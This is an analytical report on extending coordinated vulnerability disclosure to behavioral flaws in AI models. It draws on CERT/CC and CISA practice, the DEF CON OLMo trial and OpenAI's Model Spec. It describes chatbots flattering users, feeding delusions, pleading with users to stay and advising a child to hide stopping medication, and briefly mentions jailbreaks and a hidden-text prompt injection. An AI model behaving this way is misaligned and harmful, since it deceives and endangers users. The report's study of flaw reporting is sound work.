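# What AI developers owe after credible notice of a behavioral flaw in a model

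## How software security handles a reported vulnerability

In software security, the customary way to handle a reported weakness is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds the weakness reports it privately to the company, the company gets time to repair it, and then the public learns of it. Nobody has settled what an AI developer must do when an outsider shows that its model harms users, for example by flattering them into a bad decision or by agreeing with a delusion until they believe it more firmly.

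Some model evaluators already treat security weaknesses and behavioral flaws differently. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, the nonprofit evaluator Transluce generally warns a developer of a security weakness before publishing. For manipulation or flattery, it decides case by case whether to give any warning. To judge whether the security custom could also cover behavioral flaws, we need to know what it requires of each party.

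The custom grew up around vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that someone can exploit to break a system's security. For example, a researcher might test an accounting program and find that its login form passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. A stranger could then read every customer's records by typing a database command in place of a name. The researcher now has information that the company needs and that a thief would pay for.

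### From discovery to publication

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled vulnerability cases since 1988. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. CERT/CC distinguishes the finder of a vulnerability from the reporter, though one person is often both, and the vendor, who makes the product, from the deployer, who runs it. A coordinator sometimes acts as an intermediary between the parties.

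Someone who finds a vulnerability is not obliged to report it. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes doing nothing as a reasonable choice for a finder who is busy or when the code isn't theirs. A finder who decides to report the vulnerability writes to the company privately. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners, covers what should happen next.

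According to CISA, a good report describes the problem, assesses its impact and includes a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the weakness is real. For the accounting program, that could be the exact text to type into the login form. The company should acknowledge the report within a stated time, such as two or three business days. CISA and its partners also want companies to keep these reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook or accidentally leak them.

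Staff then triage the reports, sorting them by urgency. They check that each report is accurate, usually by reproducing the fault: they type the same text and see whether the records appear. They estimate how much damage an attacker could do and decide what to repair first. CISA recommends that companies prioritize risky vulnerabilities over new features and not assume that customers have already protected themselves. The volume of reports makes sorting hard. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's threat analysts counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August.

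The repair may be a patch, meaning a corrected piece of the program, or a change of settings that blocks the attack. CISA recommends that the company share the repair with the reporting researcher, who can check that it works. It also recommends that the company's engineers look for other instances of the same mistake, since if one form passes raw text to the database, another may too.

Last, the company publishes an advisory. It describes the vulnerability and its cause, lists the affected versions, tells customers whether attackers are already using it and how to protect themselves, and credits the researcher if the researcher agrees. CISA discourages the "silent fix", in which a company repairs a vulnerability without disclosing it. A practical reason to disclose is that customers who install their own software are slower to install an update when they do not know it fixes a vulnerability.

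The finder, the company and the users all give something up. The finder shares valuable knowledge and keeps quiet during the embargo, an agreed period of secrecy meant to keep attackers from learning of the flaw before it is fixed. In return, the finder gets credit, progress reports and some assurance that the company will fix the flaw. The company spends staff time and publicly admits a defect, but it gets a head start on attackers and testing it did not have to commission. Users, who are not consulted, keep running a program that the finder and the company know is unsafe.

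### When the company does not answer

A company that ignores the report loses control of when the flaw is made public. CERT/CC's *Somebody Stops Replying* gives a practical test for deciding that a vendor has stopped responding after first contact. The reporter must have tried repeatedly to reach the vendor and heard nothing for at least two weeks. The agreed embargo date must also have passed or, if the parties set no date, six weeks must have gone by since the vendor's last reply. The reporter may then bring in a coordinator or publish alone, preferably sending the vendor a copy a few days beforehand.

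CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says that vendors whom a reporter cannot reach often become easier to reach after a vulnerability or two has been made public without their involvement.

A software maker that does not answer questions about a reported fault may still have tried to fix it. In 2015 Ammar Askar published the details of a fault that let an attacker crash servers for the game Minecraft. Askar had twice asked the game's maker, Mojang, for news, received no answer and concluded that nobody had tried to fix the fault. Mojang had tried, but had not tested its fix against Askar's proof of concept, which still crashed the server. Askar later wrote that Mojang should have been given a final warning, and CERT/CC uses the case to argue for such warnings. The case also shows how much the process depends on a demonstration that both sides can run with the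 same result.

AI companies also use these rules when they report faults in other people's software. Anthropic's models now find many such faults, and its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) commits the company to turning to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, down from 30.

### The coordinator, the list and the standards

A reporter who wants help can send the case to CERT/CC, which may decline it if, for instance, the vulnerability is minor or staff are short of time. If CERT/CC accepts, it contacts the vendor, plans a publication date, helps test patches and alerts other companies that build on the same code. It shows the vendor and the reporter a draft of its advisory, usually a week or two before publication. The reporter still owns the information and may publish at any time.

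CERT/CC uses publication to pressure vendors. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls for disclosure by default 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. A vendor that disputes the finding can have its own statement posted alongside the disclosure.

Once a vulnerability is public, everyone needs to be sure they mean the same one. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which dates from 1999, therefore gives each vulnerability a number and a standard description. The nonprofit MITRE Corporation runs the list under contract to CISA. Many software companies assign numbers for their own products, and MITRE handles disputes. The arrangement is less secure than its importance would suggest. A contract expiry date caused panic among security staff in 2025, and *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) describes a new contract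 that removed that kind of date.

To be listed, a flaw must meet the program's definition of a vulnerability. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes that definition: a problem resulting from a weakness that someone can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means an attacker can read what should be private, alter what should stay intact, or stop the system from working.

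Two international standards cover how a vendor handles vulnerability reports. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how the vendor receives reports and tells users about repairs, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the steps in between. Under ISO/IEC 30111, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), a vendor must keep an internal policy, which should spell out who is responsible at each stage and set a target schedule for repairs. Top management should make sure the work has the resources it needs. Outsiders should have a single place to send reports, typically an email address or a web form.

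The word "must" binds only those who adopt the standard. ISO describes 29147 as applicable to vendors "who choose to practice vulnerability disclosure".

### Disclosure programs, bug bounties and safe harbor

A disclosure program is a public policy on how to report a vulnerability and what the company will then do. It should be open to anyone and need not involve money. People often confuse it with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports within a stated scope, such as certain products or kinds of fault. CISA treats the disclosure program as the foundation and the bounty as an incentive to consider later. The difference matters most to someone whose finding falls outside the bounty's scope. The company owes that person no payment, but if it also runs a disclosure program, it has still promised to read the report and deal with it.

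CISA and its partners advise companies that run bug bounties through an outside platform to check that the platform's terms do not use a non-disclosure agreement to forbid disclosure. Under such an agreement, reporters must stay silent in exchange for payment, so they cannot publish the vulnerability even if the company does nothing.

Researchers also need protection, because testing a system can look just like attacking it. In the United States, they usually worry about liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue, ban or report researchers who test in good faith. Under CISA's sample wording, the company treats research within its policy as authorized and will not pursue legal action over it. If a third party sues, the company promises only to make that authorization known, since it cannot waive anyone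 else's claims.

The sample covers lawsuits but not account bans. This omission matters much more for studying a chatbot than for testing a program on a private computer, because researchers can usually reach a chatbot only through an account with its developer. The developer's terms of service also deter research. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that bans on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can cover ordinary research if read broadly. They ask developers not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the stated rules.

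### How the custom arose

The process is a compromise between two positions. Some people held that researchers should publish everything at once, including working attack code, because only publicity made companies act and because users had a right to know. Others preferred to say nothing until a repair existed, or to say nothing at all. CERT/CC was known for taking the second position. When it announced in 2000 that it would start publishing on a 45-day schedule, Russ Cooper of the Internet Computer Security Association told Government Technology that it was trying to dispel the common belief that it withheld a great deal. Allan Paller, a research director at another security institute, said that attackers did not need 45 days.

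The new rule, which took effect on October 9, 2000, committed CERT/CC (2000) to publishing every reported vulnerability after a fixed time, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusual cases. Companies got time before publication but could not veto it. CERT/CC gave advocates of full disclosure a publication date but withheld exploit code, maintaining that far fewer people benefit from published exploits than suffer from their malicious use. The same rule appears almost word for word in its policy today. CERT/CC argues that without a responsible route to publication, people who find vulnerabilities often feel they have no choice but to go public to force the vendor to act.

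Some of this has since become law. A binding directive requires US federal civilian agencies to publish a disclosure policy, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers who operate there to maintain one, as CISA notes. Cattell and colleagues also cite American guidance for medical device makers and European rules for critical infrastructure. Most of the rest is custom, as practitioners acknowledge. CERT/CC, for example, says it has no authority to declare that its guide describes how things ought to be done.

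Customs can also change quickly. In November 2026 Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, announced shorter embargoes, saying that AI now helps attackers find the same faults sooner. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team consulted the vendors it reports to most. No legislature took part in the decision. Anthropic shortened its own embargoes three days later.

### What is different about a model

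An engineer can find the line of code in the accounting program that passes raw text to the database and rewrite it, but a language model has no line of code that produces flattery. The model is a mathematical function that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible word or piece of a word is to come next. The calculation depends on billions or more of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights a little at a time, without anyone setting them by hand, until the model predicts a huge body of text well.

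After that stage, a model can continue text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In a common form of this post-training, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. This method rewards answers that raters like, which aren't always true or good for them. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model can become sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or their interests.

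Developers can also steer a model without changing its weights. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the user's words, usually where the user can't see it. It might set a tone or rule out a topic. Changing it takes minutes, while retraining can take weeks. Two products that run on the same weights can behave quite differently if their system prompts differ.

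The same prompt can produce different answers. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a user asks for a verdict on a business plan and the model gives "promising" a probability of 60 percent and "risky" 40 percent, four runs in ten will start with "risky". Each chosen word affects the next calculation, so the answers soon diverge. If a harmful reply turns up in one run out of fifty, a tester who tries ten times will miss it about 82 percent of the time.

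Earlier messages in the conversation also alter the probabilities, as does any change the developer makes to the model. Cattell and colleagues observe that users of a hosted model generally cannot see which version they are talking to, and that outsiders cannot reproduce the original problem after a repair. Askar could repeat the attack on Minecraft and watch the server go down, but a person who reports a chatbot's behavior may have only a transcript.

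## The proposal to extend disclosure norms to model behavior

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers had suggested inviting outsiders to report harmful model behavior. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed "bias and safety bounties", modeled on bug bounties, to give outsiders a formal way to raise concerns about a particular AI system. Bounties determine who gets paid, but most security disclosure norms concern what a company does after it receives a report. Two proposals, from 2024 and 2025, tried to set norms of that kind for AI.

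### Coordinated flaw disclosure

In 2024, Sven Cattell and two co-authors proposed a full process called coordinated flaw disclosure. Cattell belongs to AI Village, which runs AI hacking events, and the co-authors work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They define a flaw as unexpected model behavior outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design", whether or not anyone can exploit it.

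They give two reasons why the security process needs changes before it can cover such flaws. One is that people expect a machine learning system to make some mistakes, so a single bad output proves little. If a spam filter misses one message, or even thousands, the developer may only need to add some training data. A report is more useful if it describes an easy, repeatable way past the filter. Some outputs are unacceptable even once, and the authors concede that someone must classify errors case by case.

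The other reason is that complaints about bias and trustworthiness often fall outside the definition of a vulnerability. They are also hard to check. A report that a model is biased may rest on an unrepresentative sample, and a developer may dismiss a sound report by citing statistics that outsiders cannot verify.

The proposal starts with an extended model card, which would give both sides a standard to measure against. In a model card, a developer describes what a model is for and where it fails. The extended card would cover the whole product, including any filters around the model, and would state the product's intent and scope. The intent is a mission statement with measurable targets. For example, the maker of a malware detector might commit to flagging no more than one harmless file in a thousand. The scope is mainly a list of known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix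 within a year.

A reporter then has to show outputs that contradict the card, so what counts as a flaw depends on what the developer has claimed. If a developer states that its chatbot gives candid feedback on business plans, it would have to answer a report that the chatbot praises bad ones. A competitor that listed flattery as a known limitation could reject a similar report as out of scope.

The proposal limits this loophole with a "common use" clause, which brings a purpose into scope once enough people use the model for it, even if the developer never intended that use. The proposal does not specify how many people are enough.

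The reporter submits sample prompts and the outputs the model should not have produced. The developer can reject the report because the samples do not support it or are statistically skewed, or because the behavior is intended or out of scope. The reporter can appeal any rejection to an independent panel, which may examine data the developer considers too sensitive to show the reporter. The panel could also recommend publishing a harm outside the card's scope. The authors acknowledge that this departs from the CVE process, in which software companies can rule on flaws in their own products.

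The last component is automated verification. Software would rerun the reported prompts to confirm the behavior, then rerun them periodically, because a problem that disappears in one version of a model can return in the next.

In a note on AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* page, Cattell called these the minimum changes needed to reuse the CVE process and explained that the paper left out the drawbacks mostly because the process was untested.

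### A trial at a hacker conference

The test took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They filed 200 reports and earned $7,400. A panel from the institute and a partner organization asked whether each reported flaw was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the model card. The panel sent most reports back at the first check, most often because the reporter had shown one example of a known kind of failure and no pattern.

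One participant, a security engineer, began by submitting single jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. To keep people interested, the panel started paying $50 for a striking single example and $500 for a demonstrated pattern. Participants could mass-produce the $50 jailbreaks, so the panel had stopped paying for them by the end of the first day. The engineer complained, then learned to demonstrate patterns and left with $2,350.

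A policy researcher noticed that OLMo's model card could be read as supporting legal advice, and showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes made up the law. The developer edited the card to rule out that use. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes harm to responsible users much less likely. The edit also removed the contradiction between the card and OLMo's behavior, so the flaw, as Cattell and colleagues define it, no longer existed. The model itself had not changed, and someone who never read the card could still ask it for legal advice.

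### Standard reports, protected researchers and a coordination center

The second proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (March 2025), has 34 authors from AI, security, law and policy. It focuses less on judging reports than on getting them to the right people without endangering the sender. Longpre and Appel, who summarized it, make three requests.

Under the proposal, researchers would use a standard flaw report that identifies the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the behavior and the policy it violates. For a flaw in a model's outputs, the report should also include how often the bad output appears across relevant prompts, because a single example can't show how common it is.

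Under the proposal, developers would run disclosure programs that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Researchers would be able to report flaws anonymously and stay in contact while the company reproduces and mitigates them. Safe harbor would protect researchers from punitive account bans as well as lawsuits, according to *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

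Their third request is for a Disclosure Coordination Center. A flaw in one model often appears in others with similar designs or training data, but a researcher may tell only one company. The center would pass each report to every affected developer, host, app maker or agency, and later to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would decide how long to delay public disclosure and handle requests for more time.

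Some of the authors have a commercial interest in the outcome. *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, by Cohen and Sherrets, endorses a "default to disclosure" for AI flaws. Both work for HackerOne, which runs bounty and disclosure programs for other companies.

Parts of the proposal now exist. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, a tool for writing one standard report and sending it to many recipients, though only a few were connected at launch. One recipient is CERT/CC, the closest thing so far to the proposed center. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff will review these reports and, where warranted, coordinate disclosure among the affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers,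 but only for exploitable weaknesses, so it is unclear what they could issue for a flaw such as a chatbot's tendency to flatter users.

Adoption among companies is patchy. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no public channel even for security reports. Only 48 vendors had policies that mentioned AI-specific problems. Two-thirds of those policies included some form of safe harbor, compared with 18 percent of the policies that did not mention AI. The data end in August 2025, five months after the proposal was published, so they are better evidence of the starting point than of the proposal's effect. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, still judged AI flaw reporting to be decades behind software flaw reporting.

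### The argument in five premises

Some supporters of coordinated disclosure doubt how much of security practice will carry over. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, recommend standard flaw reports and safe harbor for AI. They also warn that combining security testing practices with AI's own problems "assumes transferability that may not hold", because AI systems behave probabilistically and their effects depend on the people around them. Whether the custom carries over to behavior depends on five premises:

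1. Outsiders find harmful behavior that developers miss.
2. Behavior can be specified well enough to judge a report right or wrong.
3. A developer can repair the behavior in bounded time.
4. A private period before publication reduces harm.
5. Without an agreed duty, developers respond too little.

If all five hold, a developer that receives credible notice owes the reporter and the public acknowledgement, investigation, repair or a reasoned refusal, and publication by a deadline. Credible notice here means a report specific and well supported enough that a reasonable developer would investigate it.

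The case for premise 1 is that many flaws appear only once millions of people use a model. Stanford HAI considers in-house teams and approved contractors inadequate for finding the full range of real-world risks. But a developer can see far more conversations than any outsider, and useful outside reports arrive mixed with useless ones. GitHub split its bug bounty program into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

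Premise 2 fails if reasonable people cannot agree on what the model should have done. The DEF CON panel found that how harmful a reply was sometimes depended on why the user was asking, and that material forbidden in one culture may be celebrated in another. Longpre and colleagues, who want more reporting, accept that defining a reportable flaw involves "normative choices about acceptable AI behavior".

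CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, expects fixes for machine learning systems to be slow, partial and costly, even for security weaknesses. Similarly, OpenAI has said it excludes some model problems from its bounty because it cannot fix them directly. If they are right, a deadline might often pass without a repair.

Premise 4 applies secrecy, a defense against attackers, to model behavior. Flattery can harm users without an attacker, so secrecy may only prolong the harm to users who could have been on their guard. CSET recommends that disclosures inform users as well as vendors, and Transluce generally gives advance notice only for weaknesses that malicious actors could exploit and that have a feasible technical fix.

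In support of premise 5, Longpre told Stanford HAI that the usual routes, private emails and public shaming on social media, don't ensure a repair. Yet developers have their own reasons to fix a product that harms their customers. Cattell and colleagues themselves assume that vendors want to hear about flaws so they can fix them. Vendors have also been revising their policies without any agreed duty toward people who report model behavior. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and 2025, although some of these excluded AI problems from scope.

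Some parts of the conclusion can hold even if others fail. A developer that cannot repair a behavior on schedule can still investigate it and explain why it cannot meet the schedule. If secrecy does not reduce harm, the report should be published sooner, but the developer's other obligations remain. More of the conclusion depends on premise 2, because a developer that cannot tell a sound report from a mistaken one can do little more than acknowledge receipt.

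### A norm, a promise or a law

Saying that a developer "owes" these steps could mean three things. It could mean that the steps are a voluntary norm, like most vulnerability disclosure. Companies follow such a norm because their peers do and because researchers will criticize them if they don't. Longpre had something like this in mind when he told Stanford HAI that flaw reporting has to become accepted practice. A developer that ignores the norm loses some goodwill and perhaps some control over when the flaw becomes public.

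It could also be a contractual promise. A developer might write the steps into its disclosure policy or bounty terms, for example by committing to answer every report about manipulation within ten days. Safe harbor already works roughly this way. The developer chooses the wording and can usually change it for later reports. Whether a researcher could enforce the promise would depend on the terms and on local contract law, and users harmed by the flaw might not be parties to the contract.

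A legal duty would come from a legislature or a court and would bind even developers that had made no voluntary commitment. Such a law would not necessarily help the people who report flaws. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten US state bills on the most advanced AI models. All ten regulate developers, and none gives a safe harbor to security researchers who use AI in their work.

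The strength of the objections depends on the version of the proposal. Under a voluntary norm, a company and a researcher can accept a vague definition of a flaw and argue over each case. A court that penalizes a developer needs a definition it can apply, so doubts about premise 2 count most against a legal duty. A contract partly avoids this problem because the developer writes the definition. But the developer can also rewrite it after an awkward report, as OLMo's developer did when it ruled out legal advice.

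## What counts as a behavioral flaw

OLMo kept giving legal advice after its developer ruled it out in the model card. Whether OLMo still had a flaw depends on the definition of "flaw", which differs between the two main proposals for reporting AI flaws. They differ most over behavior that the developer wanted.

### Intent or policy

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope stated in the model card, so what counts as a flaw depends largely on how detailed the card is. Meta released Llama 2 with an extensive card. The French company Mistral released a model meant for others to build into their own systems, and Cattell and colleagues consider its card too sparse for their process.

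Defining a behavioral flaw as output that contradicts the developer's stated intent works well for accidents. If a company builds a tutor to correct pupils' mistakes and the tutor praises the mistakes, its output is flawed under this definition, and nobody has to argue about whether praise is bad. But even in such cases, a model card can contain conflicting promises. A developer that promises both encouragement and candor can defend a flattering reply as encouragement.

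Deliberate designs are harder to classify as flaws. Suppose a companion app's chatbot answers every goodbye with a plea to stay, because the company found that pleas lengthen conversations. The behavior is expected and intended, so the company could reject a report about it as "in-intent", and the reporter could only appeal to the panel.

Longpre and colleagues use a broader definition in *FLARE-AI*. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" related to safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. This definition doesn't depend on what the developer wanted. The pleading chatbot has a flaw if a policy against manipulating users applies, even an unwritten one. OLMo's invention of a law probably counts too, regardless of what its model card now excludes.

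The word "implicit" is a problem in this version because an implicit policy isn't written down. Both sides have to infer it from the company's other promises or from what most people would find unacceptable, and they may infer different things. A strange new behavior might also breach no identifiable policy. If a model began, unprompted, to answer grieving users in the voice of their dead relatives, "unexpected and outside the intent" would describe the problem even if no one could identify a policy it breached.

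Each definition leaves out something that matters, so this report combines them. A behavioral flaw is a harmful or unintended pattern in how a model responds, and it can occur without an attacker or a breach of a computer system. A single bad answer usually doesn't count, though how many bad answers it takes to show a pattern is a question of evidence.

### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

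In December 2025, US state and territorial Attorneys General (2025) wrote to AI companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, about harmful chatbot replies. In one example, a chatbot told the user of a child's account to stop taking prescribed mental health medication, then explained how to hide this from the parents.

If a model tends to advise users to stop taking their medication, that tendency is a flaw, even if every user so far has ignored the advice. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to harm. A business creates a hazard if it puts this model into an app for teenagers with depression, because the people most likely to act on the advice now receive it. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already occurred, as when a teenager stops the medication and ends up in the hospital.

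*FLARE-AI* defines "vulnerability" and "hazard" in the same core words and notes that security professionals use the first term and safety engineers the second. The narrower security meaning of "vulnerability" requires a weakness that an attacker can exploit, which distinguishes it from a hazard. For example, a chatbot has a vulnerability in this sense if it obeys hidden text on a web page and sends the user's private messages to a stranger.

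The FLARE-AI form sorts reports with yes-or-no questions, including whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. A third question identifies child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal to possess even as evidence, and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. For flattery, the answer to the question about bad intent will often be no, so the report won't look like the ones security teams usually handle.

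An incident does not prove that a flaw exists. Someone may come to harm after a long conversation in which the model answered sensibly throughout.

### Sycophancy, manipulation and validation spirals

The Attorneys General describe sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Their examples go beyond compliments to validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. The list ends with "in ways that were not intended", so a company that intended its model to flatter users could argue that the description doesn't apply. But they also object to "dark patterns", designs that impair users' autonomy, for instance by manipulating them into coming back.

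Manipulation means influencing what people believe or do by getting around their judgment, for example by hiding relevant facts or exploiting loneliness. It differs from sycophancy because the model steers the user instead of following the user's lead, though a single reply can do both. If a user complains about friends, a chatbot might agree that the friends never understood the user and suggest relying on the chatbot instead.

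A validation spiral is a long exchange in which the model's agreement and the user's false belief strengthen each other. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that they have made a scientific discovery. They assume that a knowledgeable assistant is three times as likely to praise a real discovery as a mistaken one. Each round of praise then triples the odds, so after three rounds the odds are 27 to 9 and the user is 75 percent sure. But if the model praises every idea, its praise contains no information, and the user should have stayed at 10 percent.

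The model also contributes to the spiral, since a history of agreement in the conversation can make further agreement more likely. Even the user's doubts can make the spiral worse if the chatbot responds with reassurance. The attorneys general quote one chatbot telling a user that "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy'".

Training can turn raters' mild preference for flattery into a near-constant habit in the model, even if the developer doesn't want to deceive anyone. Suppose raters compare a flattering reply with a candid one and choose the flattering one 60 percent of the time. The model that scores answers during post-training then rates flattery slightly higher, and training exaggerates the difference. In the standard mathematical treatment, a 60-to-40 preference gives odds of 1.5 to 1, and training raises that 1.5 to a power that depends on how hard the developer pushes for high scores.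 If the two replies were equally likely at first and the power is ten, the model ends up giving about 58 flattering replies for every candid one.

Ratings from ordinary users can make this worse. The attorneys general single out thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which capture how a reply felt at the time. Someone in a manic episode may well rate encouragement higher than a suggestion to sleep. OpenAI linked such ratings to the sycophancy of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Manipulation could arise the same way if a developer rewarded a model for the time users spent in the app, since the model would score well by pleading with users to stay whenever they said goodbye.

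### Published behavior documents as a standard

Someone reporting flattery as a flaw can start with what the developer has published about how its models should behave. The most detailed provisions are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 edition), which says the assistant is there to help users, not to flatter them or always agree with them. It also says that the facts in an answer should not change with the phrasing of the question, and that a user who asks for a critique should get constructive feedback.

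The Spec forbids the assistant to steer users toward "an agenda of its own", including through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. Under a separate provision on delusions and mania, the assistant should acknowledge the user's feelings "without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief" that might lead to distress. In one example, a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants to fly to Iceland the next day. The approved reply suggests rest and a talk with a professional or someone the user trusts, while the prohibited reply lists cheap flights.

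No user or business can override the rule on delusions, but the sycophancy rule is a default that either can switch off with an explicit instruction. A business could therefore use OpenAI's model to build a coach that praises everything, without contradicting the Spec. An outsider who reports the praise usually cannot see the system prompt, so they cannot tell whether the model is malfunctioning or following instructions.

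The manipulation rule has a similar gap, because it covers only an agenda of the model's "own". The Spec lets a business instruct the model to argue one side of a political question, and acknowledges that the person reading the response may not know about the instruction. Someone reporting such a response as a flaw would have to rely on other commitments, such as OpenAI's promise not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

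According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a public target helps people tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature". The company usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behavior, so some mismatches are expected. When training teaches a model something contrary to the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behavior or the Spec. Changing the Spec resembles the edit to OLMo's card, although outsiders can at least see a change to a public document. The Spec covers only the model, not features such as memory, which stores details about a user between conversations.

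The standard changes often. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users under 18 in December. The current edition, dated October 29, 2026, follows the five values listed in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the editions and found that they were similar in philosophy and practice and that the promise about manipulation was unchanged. The new edition adds criticism of a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases, the ones a reporter and a developer would argue about.

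Anthropic trains its models on a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces this document as a detailed description of the company's vision for Claude's values and behavior, and warns that outputs might not always live up to it. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules. Someone reporting a flaw probably needs less argument to show that a model broke a rule than to show a lapse of character.

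### Marketing, law and the user's interests

If a developer has not published such a document, a reporter may be able to use its advertising instead. Cattell and colleagues observe that people generally learn what a system is intended to do from product descriptions. If a company sells a chatbot as an honest writing coach, a reporter can compare the chatbot's assessments of bad essays with that claim. Advertising is usually vaguer than a specification, however, and if a company promises only "a friend who's always there", there is little to test.

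The law applies regardless of what the company has promised. The attorneys general point to state laws that require warnings about risks and forbid defective products and unfair or deceptive practices. They wrote that they were "concerned" that companies were violating these laws, which is an accusation rather than a court's finding. Their terms are also very broad. They define a "delusional output" as one that is false or likely to mislead, which covers ordinary factual errors as well as replies that feed a user's delusion.

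A reporter can also appeal directly to the user's interests. This covers harms that no rule prohibits, but someone has to decide what those interests are. The October 2026 Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, asks the model to consider how users might respond if they noticed consequences they had overlooked or had a chance to think more deliberately. It also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. An outside reporter runs the same risk when claiming that flattery harms people who enjoy it. The claim is stronger if some of those people later regret what they did on the model's advice.

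### Turning a standard into a test

A model's factual answers should not depend on how a question is phrased. To measure whether they do, a tester can ask a question neutrally many times, then repeat it with the user's opinion attached. Suppose the model endorses a false claim in 5 percent of the neutral runs and 40 percent of the runs in which the user says they believe it. The difference, 35 percentage points, measures how much the model gives way to the user. The neutral runs separate sycophancy from ignorance, since a model that endorses the claim 40 percent of the time in both versions is wrong for some reason other than the user's opinion.

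Feedback on a poem has no correct answer, but a tester can still check it by changing who the user says wrote the poem. If the model praises a poem when the user claims to have written it and criticizes the same poem when the user attributes it to a stranger, at least one of the verdicts depended partly on whether the user claimed to be the author.

OpenAI has published tests, called Model Spec Evals, which cover as many of the Spec's provisions as possible with a small number of examples each. They can show which provisions a model tends to break, but a few examples per provision give little evidence of how often users encounter the problem. OpenAI reports that compliance has improved over successive models. It considers most of the improvement real and attributes a small part to judging older models by newer rules.

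### Hard cases

Most users may like a warm conversational style that harms a few of them. If it harms one user in 10,000 and the product has 300 million users, it harms 30,000 people. Because the developer intended the warmth, it could reject a report of this harm under the definition by Cattell and colleagues. The October 2025 Spec provides a better basis for a report. It doesn't forbid warmth, but it does forbid any relationship "that undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". When a user confesses romantic feelings, the Spec approves a friendly reply telling the user that the feelings are fine if they don't lead to withdrawal from real life. It prohibits a reply that claims a special connection and tells the user not to worry about other people. A useful report would therefore include a test of what the model does when users say they are giving up on their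 friends. If the model encourages them, it has a flaw that the developer can repair without making the product cold for everyone else.

A companion character that claims to be alive may be doing what the user asked. The Spec tells the assistant to avoid confident claims about its own consciousness, but this is among its weakest rules, and a user can override it by asking for role-play, even without mentioning the rule. The Spec also does not treat invention as lying when the user has no good reason to expect the truth. The attorneys general are stricter and count humanlike claims as misleading. They cite a Reuters report about a retiree whom a Meta chatbot invited to New York and who never returned home.

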